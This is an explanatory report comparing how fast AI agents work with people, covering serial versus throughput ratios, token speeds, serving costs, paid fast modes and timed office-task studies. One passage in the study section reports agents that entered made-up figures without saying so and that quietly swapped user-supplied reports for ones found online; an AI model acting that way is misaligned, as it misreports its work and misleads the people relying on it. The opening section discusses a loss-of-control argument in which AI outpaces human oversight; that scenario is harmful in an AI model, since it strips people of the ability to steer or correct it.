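# How Fast AI Agents Work Compared with People: Task Time, Parallel Copies, Errors and Cost

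## What it means for an agent to be faster than a person

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the results and act again. Companies now give agents jobs that would take a person hours, especially in programming, and often state how many times faster the agent is. These figures can mean several things. The same agent may finish a task in an eighth of the time a person takes, need half the person's time once someone has discarded its failures, and let a reviewer produce four times as much in a day.

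Some arguments about the dangers of AI rest on such figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki entry, describes how speed could lead to it. The argument is that AI may bring very rapid change in technology and society, while people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. Events could come to move so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them. The entry also lists objections, including that AI would speed up the detection of risks as well as the risks themselves, and that it is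 unclear how much deliberate steering has ever contributed to a civilization's survival.

Some versions of the argument concern how quickly new technologies arrive or society changes, which nobody can time with a clock. The claim that AI systems act much faster than the people they replace can be measured, and its proponents tend to assume a large speedup. In an analogy from an essay by Anthony Aguirre, relayed by the newsletter Import AI, a chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed, so several working weeks pass there each time the executive sleeps, and the staff learn to work around the boss. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the next few years, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The 50-fold speed shortens each task, while the million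 copies let more tasks run at the same time.

### Where an agent's time goes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and they produce output one token at a time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act by itself. The software around it, called the harness, passes its requests to the tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model receives at each step. An agent's speed therefore depends on the whole system, including the model, harness and tools. In the paper's tests on four scientific tasks, what the user told the agent at the start affected its scores more than the size of the model or the time limit did.

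Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, repeating until it returns an answer. The agent then waits while the programmer reads the answer and asks for something else. Wall-clock time, the elapsed time from start to finish, is therefore the sum of the time spent generating text, waiting for tools and waiting for people.

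*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) from the daily work of 43 developers. Waiting for people took 92.3 percent of the time, tools 4.8 percent and text generation 3.3 percent. Much of the waiting came from sessions that developers left open for hours or days, and capping each pause at one hour lowered the share spent waiting for people to 64.3 percent. Within a single request, from the user's message to the agent's final answer, there was no waiting for people; tools took about 60 percent of the time and generation about 40 percent. The average request lasted 4.3 minutes, of which tools took 2.5, so even with instant text generation the developer would have waited about 2.5 minutes.

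The share of an agent's running time spent on the language model varies a good deal with the work. Among ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), something other than the model dominated the running time in half. An agent that operated a graphical desktop spent over 70 percent of its time on the simulated desktop, and an automated research agent spent 90 percent on running experiments. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several agent frameworks and found that waiting for the model took 47 to 78 percent of the time and tools took 22 to 43 percent. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model took 71 to 98 percent on its benchmarks. A faster model therefore speeds up jobs that consist mostly of reading and reasoning, but hardly affects jobs that wait on a slow program.

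### Three ratios

The *serial speed ratio* is human time divided by agent time on one task, each working alone. The *success-adjusted speed ratio* also counts time spent on failed attempts, checking and repair as agent time. The *throughput ratio* is the amount of work a group of agents finishes per day divided by the amount one person or team finishes per day.

An invented example shows how far measures of speed can differ. A person needs 8 hours for a job. An agent needs 1 hour per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person needs 1 hour to check each attempt. Counting only the agent's working time on one attempt, it is 8 times faster than the person, which is a serial ratio of 8.

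Half of the attempts fail, so an accepted job takes two attempts on average. Each costs an hour of running and an hour of checking, which makes 4 hours in all and an adjusted ratio of 2. (The section on professional work gives the general formula for review and retries.)

Suppose a reviewer working an 8-hour day can check eight attempts and accepts about four. An unaided worker finishes one job a day, so the throughput ratio is about 4. A single agent that starts a new attempt every hour keeps the reviewer fully occupied. Using a hundred agents would not raise throughput, because the reviewer couldn't check the extra attempts.

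Employers check an agent's work so that they can rely on it. An agent acting outside anyone's control would not need these checks if it could tell for itself whether an attempt had worked. Without them, the example agent needs two hours per success on average, a ratio of 4. If ten copies of it (a copy is one running instance of a model) tried the same job at once and their failures were independent, there would be a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success within the hour. The ratio that includes checking time, which suits an office, may therefore be too low for the loss-of-control argument.

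Serial speed and throughput also differ because a model must have all the earlier tokens before it can produce the next, whereas chips can process many independent requests side by side. Adding chips therefore increases the number of copies much more readily than the speed of each copy. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time of an earlier generation of models, puts sequential output at about 50 tokens a second.

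Parallel copies help most when the work divides into separate pieces. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR tracks how difficult a task AI agents can complete, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats debugging a complex system as a long task because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

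### Choices that move the result

Small changes to the invented example move the three ratios by different amounts, and sometimes leave one of them where it was.

| Change to the example | Serial ratio | Success-adjusted ratio | Throughput ratio, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| The person knows the project and needs only 4 hours | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent runs twice as fast | 16 | 2.7 | 4 |
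| Nobody counts the failed attempts | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Half the jobs are beyond the agent, and after one failed attempt the reviewer does them by hand | 8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

**The human baseline.** For most of its tasks, METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. These people start each task without prior context. METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need, and suggests reading a "2-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The same agent would look slower compared with somebody who has worked on the project for years, and in the second row of the table its whole adjusted advantage disappears.

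Other baselines are estimates of how long a person would take. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by May 2026 about 81 percent of sampled individual users of Codex had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than half an hour. Workers' own reports of how long a job would have taken are also estimates, usually for jobs that nobody did by hand. Any error in the estimated human time carries over into a speed ratio calculated from it.

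METR says agents are "typically several times faster" than people on tasks they complete successfully. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR's baseline also excludes people's failed attempts, so the comparison covers only successful runs for both agents and people.

How much a failure matters depends on whether a retry would help. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The example's figure of two attempts per accepted job assumes that every job belongs to the mixed group. If the agent would always fail on half of the jobs, the last row of the table applies. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54 percent of the variation in scores came from repeating an identical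 set-up, which suggests that a second attempt at their tasks had a fair chance of ending differently. Neither finding can safely be applied to other work, and it is impossible to tell from an average success rate alone whether retries would help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, regardless of what the agent achieved. So 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work that day. The ratio of agent days to human days is therefore 3.1 to 1 if an agent's day is counted as 8 hours, but about 1 to 1 if it is counted as 24.

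The choice between working hours and calendar time also affects the comparison for a single task. A person who needs 16 working hours starts at nine in the morning and finishes at five the next afternoon, 32 hours later. An agent that does the job in 2 hours is 8 times faster by working hours and 16 times faster by the calendar. Working hours are the right measure for comparing labor productivity, while calendar time seems right for a race against an institution that closes at night.

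An agent's speed depends partly on what someone paid for. METR does not publish exact running times for agents because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the details of the set-up. Two teams can time the same model on the same task and both correctly report different ratios. Faster text generation does not help a reviewer who is already busy all day, so doubling the agent's speed leaves the last column of the table at 4.

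The comparison also depends on the time limit. *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which METR published in 2024, gave agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. With a total of two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours the people were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those models are long out of date, but the measurement problem remains, because an agent can be quicker than a person to a first result without being quicker to a good one.

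### Human thinking counted in tokens

The comparisons so far are all between clock times. Forecasts about large numbers of agents often start from tokens instead, so they need a token rate for people. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, proposed one in 2025. It used a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute rather than a speaking or writing speed, because people think a good deal more than they say. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8 a second, and roughly 240,000 over an eight-hour day.

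In the *TraceLab* sessions, the median speed, counting the delay before the first token, was 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex. That is four to six times as fast as a person thinks, but the ratio depends on the estimate of human thinking speed. AI 2027 equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. On Epoch AI's lower figure, 500 words a second would be nearly 80 times human speed.

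A larger difficulty is that a model and a person may need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Epoch AI checked its conversion against METR's tasks and found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. By the 380-word rule, a person gets through 30,000 tokens in that hour, so one human token corresponds to between 3 and 33 of the model's. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI combined the two methods because it did not trust a one-to-one conversion.

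The number of tokens an agent needs to do an hour of human work can cancel its apparent advantage in speed. At 50 tokens a second, the agent would take 33 minutes to write 100,000 tokens and more than five and a half hours to write a million, not counting tool time, while the person takes one hour. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that agents are several times faster on the tasks they complete. Perhaps successful runs use token counts near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, or perhaps the range includes tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. METR does not publish the running times that would settle the question.

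## How fast a model produces text, and what extra speed costs

The company running a model largely determines how fast the model produces text by choosing how many users share the same chips. Customers can now pay for more speed.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and chips produce text by running tokens through calculations with those weights. They first process the prompt, which is everything the user and the harness have sent. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips process them in parallel. For each token, they store intermediate results that later tokens will need. Engineers call this stage prefill and the stored results the KV cache.

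In the next stage, decoding, the chips produce one token, add it to the text and run the model again to produce another. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's weights and the user's stored context from memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, could run on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once, as the rack must for each token it writes, takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Reading the stored context of a user with about 8,500 tokens of text adds half a microsecond. By this calculation, the rack processes one user's 8,000-token prompt in about a millisecond but needs 869 milliseconds to write a 1,000-token answer. Calculations take the most time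 while the rack processes the prompt (prefill), but the processors mostly wait for memory while it writes the answer (decoding).

At that rate a lone user would get about 1,150 tokens a second, far more than this hardware delivers in practice. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share the newer model's design. In the best fit, memory ran at about 30 percent of its rated speed and each pass had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. That delay alone limits decoding to about 200 passes a second.

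Speculative decoding lets providers get more than one token out of a pass. A small, quick model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This check preserves the large model's probabilities, so the text is no worse. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil (2025) estimates in *Inference economics of language models* that the technique can halve the time per token at the same cost.

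### Sharing the chips

Every user needs the same model weights, so reading them from memory once can serve many people. Providers group requests into a batch and generate one token for each request on every pass. The table applies Epoch AI's formulas to requests with 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. It leaves out speculative decoding and the losses that Epoch AI later corrected for, so it illustrates the trade-off between speed and cost but overstates the speeds.

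| Requests in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 330 | 667,000 |

Serving 869 users at once instead of one multiplies the rack's output by 580 and reduces each user's speed by only a third, because they all share each reading of the weights. Beyond 869 users, the processors have no idle time left, so each extra user slows the others without raising total output. The limit is lower for longer prompts. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI takes as typical of coding agents, the rack reaches it at about 130 users.

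A provider could also spread the model over more chips so that each has fewer weights to read. Erdil finds that the time chips spend communicating keeps companies from serving models much faster this way. The chips must combine their partial results several times in each of the model's layers. Every exchange takes a few millionths of a second however little data it involves, and exchanges among more chips take longer.

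Llama 3 70B is an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. If one Nvidia H100 chip could hold all the weights at 2 bytes each, it would take about 42 milliseconds to read them, and the user would get 24 tokens a second. With 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and the exchanges between chips take 2.6, which gives about 234 tokens a second, the maximum in the simple version of Erdil's model. With 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges take 5.8, and the speed drops to about 160 tokens a second.

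Larger models produce text more slowly, even at their top speed. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. The rule roughly matched the speeds providers achieved in 2024.

For short conversations, Erdil finds that doubling memory speed shortens the time per token by about 20 percent or less. Epoch AI estimates a larger role for memory in Kimi, but its 30 percent figure also includes the time chips spend sending data to each other.

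Agents tend to accumulate long contexts, and the two analyses agree that memory matters most in that situation. Erdil considers Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. For each new token, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of that user's stored context. They also read 244 gigabytes of weights, but that read is shared by everyone in the batch, so with more than about seven such users the chips spend longer reading contexts than weights. Renting H100 chips for $2 an hour, a provider would pay about $6 per million new tokens just to read the contexts, and a larger batch would not reduce that. Newer designs compress the stored context, and DeepSeek-V3 keeps about a sixth as much per token.

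Extra speed can also become very expensive in Erdil's full model. At a setting that balances speed against cost, Llama 3 70B writes 107 tokens a second for each of 136 users on seven chips, at $0.27 per million tokens. Its maximum is 189 tokens a second, with 24 chips serving a single user. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $70 per million tokens, which is about 260 times the cost for 1.8 times the speed. Few providers would go that far, since a slightly lower speed lets many users share the chips. These figures are for 2024 chips and models, and the amounts have changed since.

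### Speeds that benchmarks and customers measure

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany an open benchmark of AI chips and software, use two measures to describe the trade-off between speed and cost. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput is the number per second that each chip processes for all users combined. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, another benchmark, plots nearly the same two measures against each other.

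Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a software vendor's page, reprints results from individual runs of the benchmark. In a replay of a coding agent's session on Nvidia's B300 chip, the open model Kimi K3 wrote 220 tokens a second when it had one request to serve. In a run that served many users, each user received 50 tokens a second, less than a quarter of that speed, while each chip processed 6,083 tokens a second at an estimated computing cost of $0.10 per million. The chip's total may well include tokens from the prompts, which make up most of the traffic in agent work, so dividing it by 50 could overstate the number of users.

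Customers mostly get speeds near the slower end. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI measured about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Speeds varied widely over time. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 for the later Claude Opus 5. These models write at roughly four to seven times the speed of human thought.

The route a request takes also affects its speed. The software company WorkOS timed whole coding runs and found that the same work took 1,544 seconds through OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call the model, and 2,230 seconds through Codex. Over the whole run, the agent wrote 39.2 tokens a second through the API and 28.1 through Codex. WorkOS had only four runs of each, but it was repeating an earlier result. The two speeds differ by a factor of about 1.4, so an agent's speed over one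 route depends on the route as well as the model.

### Fast modes and what they cost

Since early 2026 the largest AI companies have let customers pay for quicker output from the same model.

| Service | Speed against standard | Price against standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times | up to 6 times |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, Fast mode (May 2026) | 1.5 times | 2.5 times, in credits |
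| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode (from July 2026) | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (August 2026) | up to 14 times | not announced |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode (November 2026) | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

Extra speed has become cheaper, as the table shows. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported in February that Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for the fast version of a model that normally cost $25, or six times as much. By November, fast mode on its newest model cost only twice the standard price for the same gain in speed, at $80 per million output tokens against $40, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation also gives a factor of two for GPT-5.6 Sol, as does its *GPT-6 Astra* page for the newer flagship, which would cost $100 per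 million output tokens in that mode. It is hard to know how much of the fall in the premium came from cheaper serving and how much from competition. Codex is priced differently. OpenAI's *Speed* page lists 2.5 times as many credits for GPT-5.5 to run only 50% faster.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes fast mode as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in ability. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), the only change is a smaller batch, meaning that fewer users share each chip at once. A chip costs the same per hour however many users share it, so each token costs more when the chip produces fewer of them. Anthropic does not confirm this explanation, but it fits the trade-off in the benchmarks.

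Most of these offers give an upper limit ("up to"), so customers may get less. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment to its enterprise customers in *Fast mode for API Customers*, which promises more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol 99 percent of the time, and more than 50 for GPT-5.5.

Ultrafast mode depends on different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers, on chips from Cerebras. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The model's weights stay in that memory, spread over several wafers, and the tokens pass from one wafer to the next, which avoids most of the memory traffic that slows ordinary chips.

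GPT-5.6 Sol can write 750 tokens, or about 560 words, a second, which is about 90 times Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed. AI 2027 forecast 500 words a second by the end of 2027 and equated that with 50 times human thinking speed, so a model on sale in 2026 already writes as fast as the scenario predicted. However, this speed is available to a few customers, not across a million copies. Estimates of how many agents the available chips could run, which a later section covers, assume much slower speeds. The scenario also assumes that faster writing means faster work, which is much harder to support.

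### From writing speed to task time

A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 12 times as fast as a person thinks, so it would finish a job in a twelfth of the time if both needed the same number of tokens. But on Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the model uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work. That is about 3 to 33 times as many as a person would use, so the 12-fold advantage has to be divided by that factor.

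| Writing speed | Against human thinking speed | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Time to write 1 million tokens | Speed against a person who takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 6 times | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 1.8 to 0.18 times |
| 100 tokens/s | 12 times | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 3.6 to 0.36 times |
| 750 tokens/s | 90 times | 2.2 minutes | 22 minutes | 27 to 2.7 times |

An agent that generates 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens an hour. If it needs more than that to do work that takes a person an hour, it is slower than the person even if its tools respond instantly. The table assumes every model needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did in 2025. This is probably wrong for newer models, but nobody has published an equivalent count for them.

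It also assumes that the model wrote all those tokens. Epoch AI doesn't say whether its count includes tokens the model read. Its cost estimate suggests that it doesn't, since it prices the whole amount at $10 per million, the rate for GPT-5's output, to get $1 to $10 for an hour of human work. Epoch AI's later study of computing supply assumes that a coding agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. If the count covers both in that ratio, 100,000 to 1 million tokens would include only about 4,000 to 38,000 of output, which a model could write at 100 tokens a second in 40 seconds to about six and a half minutes. The agent would then be 9 to 94 times as fast as the person, before counting any time for reading or tools. METR's "several times faster" falls between the speeds these two interpretations give, so it can't settle what Epoch AI counted.

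Users can also change how many tokens a model produces. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both offer five settings for how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and higher settings generally mean more tokens. A customer who pays for 2.5 times the speed and then picks a setting that triples the output waits longer than before.

Speed also affects the price of an hour's work. If Astra needs as many output tokens as GPT-5 did, work that takes a person an hour would cost between $10 and $100 in its Fast mode, not counting the cost of the prompts. Epoch AI puts a programmer's hour at $50 to $100. At the low end the agent is much cheaper than the programmer, but at the high end it costs as much, and a person still has to check the result.

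### What waiting for tools does to the gain

Faster text generation shortens only the time a job spends generating text. If generation takes a share *g* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *g*) + *g*/*s*) times as fast.

Cerebras tested Ultrafast on GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as reports and financial models, and published the results. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of quality. If text generation was 14 times as fast, then by the formula it took about 88 percent of the original running time. The other 12 percent did not speed up, which limited the overall gain to 5.6 times. Cerebras has an obvious interest in a high figure. The test used Codex with a medium amount of reasoning, and the percentages would be different with other settings.

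The other two rows in the table use shares from studies in the previous section. One is the 40 percent that *TraceLab* found within a single coding request. The other is 10 percent, the most that was left for the model when an agent spent 90 percent of its time running experiments.

| Work | Share of time spent generating text | Gain from text 2.5 times as fast | Gain from text 14 times as fast | Gain from instant text |
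|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent running experiments | 10% | 1.06 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Coding requests in *TraceLab* | 40% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| GDPval, in Cerebras' test | 88% | 2.1 times | 5.6 times | 8.7 times |

A customer who pays double for a fast mode gets about twice the task speed on work like GDPval, and about a third more speed on the coding requests. The smaller gain may still be worth the price to a programmer who would otherwise be waiting. At launch, Anthropic recommended its fast mode for live debugging and rapid revision, and standard speed for long unattended runs.

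A fast mode also does not shorten the time a model takes to read the prompt. An agent sends a new request after every tool call, and each time the user waits for a place in the batch and for the model to read the prompt before any text appears. Anthropic says that its fast mode mainly speeds up the tokens after the first. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro took 4.25 seconds to produce its first token in one of the InferenceX runs that Morph reprints, with 64 requests in progress on Nvidia's B200 chips. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls spends about seven minutes waiting for first tokens. Providers reduce this wait by storing the context between calls, so that the chips only have to process what is new. For Astra, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for stored tokens.

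Another Cerebras test shows a similar shortfall between two different models. The company ran the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5. It put Ultrafast's output speed at 11 times that of Fable 5, but Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes to finish the exam and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about 7 times as long. Part of the difference may come from Sol using more tokens per answer.

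OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them run several rounds in a working day. That will happen if the model spends most of the night writing. If the experiments take up most of the night, as they did for the research agent in the table, generating text 14 times faster would shorten a ten-hour night by less than an hour. A faster model may not help at all when the agent works through ordinary office software, as the section on operating a desktop computer describes.

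## People and agents timed on the same tasks

Estimates based on writing speed range from agents being several times slower than people to dozens of times faster, depending on how many tokens an hour of human work takes. Timing people and agents on the same tasks gives a more direct answer, but most such comparisons are small because somebody has to design the tasks, pay professionals to do them and mark the results.

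### Sixteen office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 office tasks that use five skills common to computer-based jobs: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, picked the skills using the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, leaving out communication and decision-making. They estimate that the five skills cover 71.9 percent of the daily tasks in 287 occupations. Fourteen of the 16 tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, and the researchers wrote the other two.

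For each task, three professionals hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, worked with any software they liked, including AI tools. Four agents also did each task once: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. That gave 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. ChatGPT and Manus showed times only to the minute, so the times in those recordings could be off by up to 60 seconds.

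The agents took 88.6 percent less time than the people. Giving up early on a task also shortens an agent's time, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that both sides completed successfully. On those tasks the agents took 88.3 percent less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

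The agents' work was much worse. Programs checked several points in each task and gave partial credit, with these average results:

| Skill | One of the tasks | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analyze a stock and prepare slides about it | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | Report how much of a program its tests cover | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | Match invoices | 71.5% | 49.3% |
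| Writing | Draft a job description for new graduates | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | Build a company's landing page | 91.7% | 60.6% |
| All 16 tasks | | 84.6% | 47.3% |

Agents did worst at engineering, although their developers have concentrated on programming. They often got stuck setting up and launching software inside the simulated office, which these tasks required. On the two writing tasks, OpenHands with Claude scored 91.7 percent, close to the people's average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Because the scores include partial credit, 47.3 percent is not the chance that an attempt is acceptable, so it can't be used to calculate a success-adjusted speed ratio.

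Some failures were hard to notice. In a task that involved copying amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet, one agent could not read the images, so it entered plausible made-up numbers without saying so. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. In data analysis, 37.5 percent of the agents' attempts contained wrong calculations, probably because the agents had made false assumptions about the instructions. Making up numbers can also make an agent look fast, because it takes less time than reading them. Limiting the comparison to successful tasks removes such cases only if the checking programs catch them.

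### Programs instead of clicks

People and agents went through the tasks in much the same order. Wang and colleagues divided each recording into steps and found that people and agents had about 75 percent of their steps in common. The figure rose to about 84 percent when they compared only agents that reached the end of the task with people who worked without AI.

People and agents carried out the steps differently. People worked with the mouse in applications such as Excel, PowerPoint and the design tool Figma, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos. To make a landing page, OpenHands with Claude wrote the page's code, while people arranged its parts on a canvas. A short program can clean a 10,000-row spreadsheet in one go, while a person editing by hand would take a long time. The advantage disappears when no program does the job reliably. One freelancer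 tried to read the bills with text-recognition software, got poor results and gave up. Looking at each bill and typing in the amounts is often easier.

On the tasks that both sides completed, agents took 96.4 percent fewer actions than people, or about one twenty-eighth as many. This gap is much larger than the 8.5-fold difference in speed, but the amount of work in an action varies. An agent can type an entire file in one action, while a person might type only a short phrase.

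The number of actions also depends on how researchers process the recordings. Wang and colleagues used a tool that logged every keystroke separately, giving an average of 5,831 actions per human recording. They then merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, which reduced the average to 981, compared with 34 for agents. In the same recordings, people took about 170 times as many actions as agents by the first count and 29 times as many by the second. An agent's average action also took about three times as long as a person's. For both reasons, elapsed time is a better measure of speed than the number of actions.

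About a quarter of the study's 48 human recordings involved AI tools. People who used AI for single steps, such as getting design ideas, worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none. People who handed it the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Only a quarter of the AI users worked that way, so the slowdown figure is based on about three recordings.

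People also did more than the instructions required. Two of the three freelancers who built the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made a page for laptops only. Part of the extra human time therefore went into a better product, and the agents' lead would probably have been smaller if they had needed to match it.

Pairing a person with an agent worked well when the agent had trouble with only one step. Manus got stuck looking for the files it needed for a data analysis. A person found the files, and Manus then did the analysis correctly in 68.7 percent less time than a person working alone.

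### What a time horizon measures

METR has timed many more people than Wang and colleagues, but mainly to measure how difficult its tasks are. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They first had people do the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then they ran each agent several times on every task and recorded how often it succeeded. Finally, for each agent, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

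p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance is 50 percent.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If the factor is 5, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 minutes and, because the curve is symmetrical, a 20 percent chance of completing one that takes 10 hours.

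The agent's running time does not appear in the formula, so an agent that took twice as long on every task would have the same horizon, as long as it stayed within METR's limits on time and tokens. If an agent with a two-hour horizon works four times as fast as a person, it spends about half an hour on a task that takes a person two hours, and gets it right about half the time. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors says that people often mistake the horizon for the agent's working time, and describes it as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate.

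A longer horizon therefore doesn't imply greater speed. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that doesn't show whether agents became faster at the tasks they could already do. Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon is rough. METR estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

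### Faster than which person?

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. It adds that many agents write code much faster than a human engineer.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75 percent of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A model that already knows the commands saves most of that time. But removing a quarter of the time makes a job only 1.3 times as fast, so most of a several-fold speed advantage must come from other things, such as writing code in one go.

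METR's contractors also start without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with five recent issues from their own code that METR's staff needed to fix. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. On one issue, the maintainer took 5 minutes and the contractor took 81. An agent working 8.5 times as fast as the contractor, as in the office study, would take about 9.5 minutes, nearly twice as long as the maintainer.

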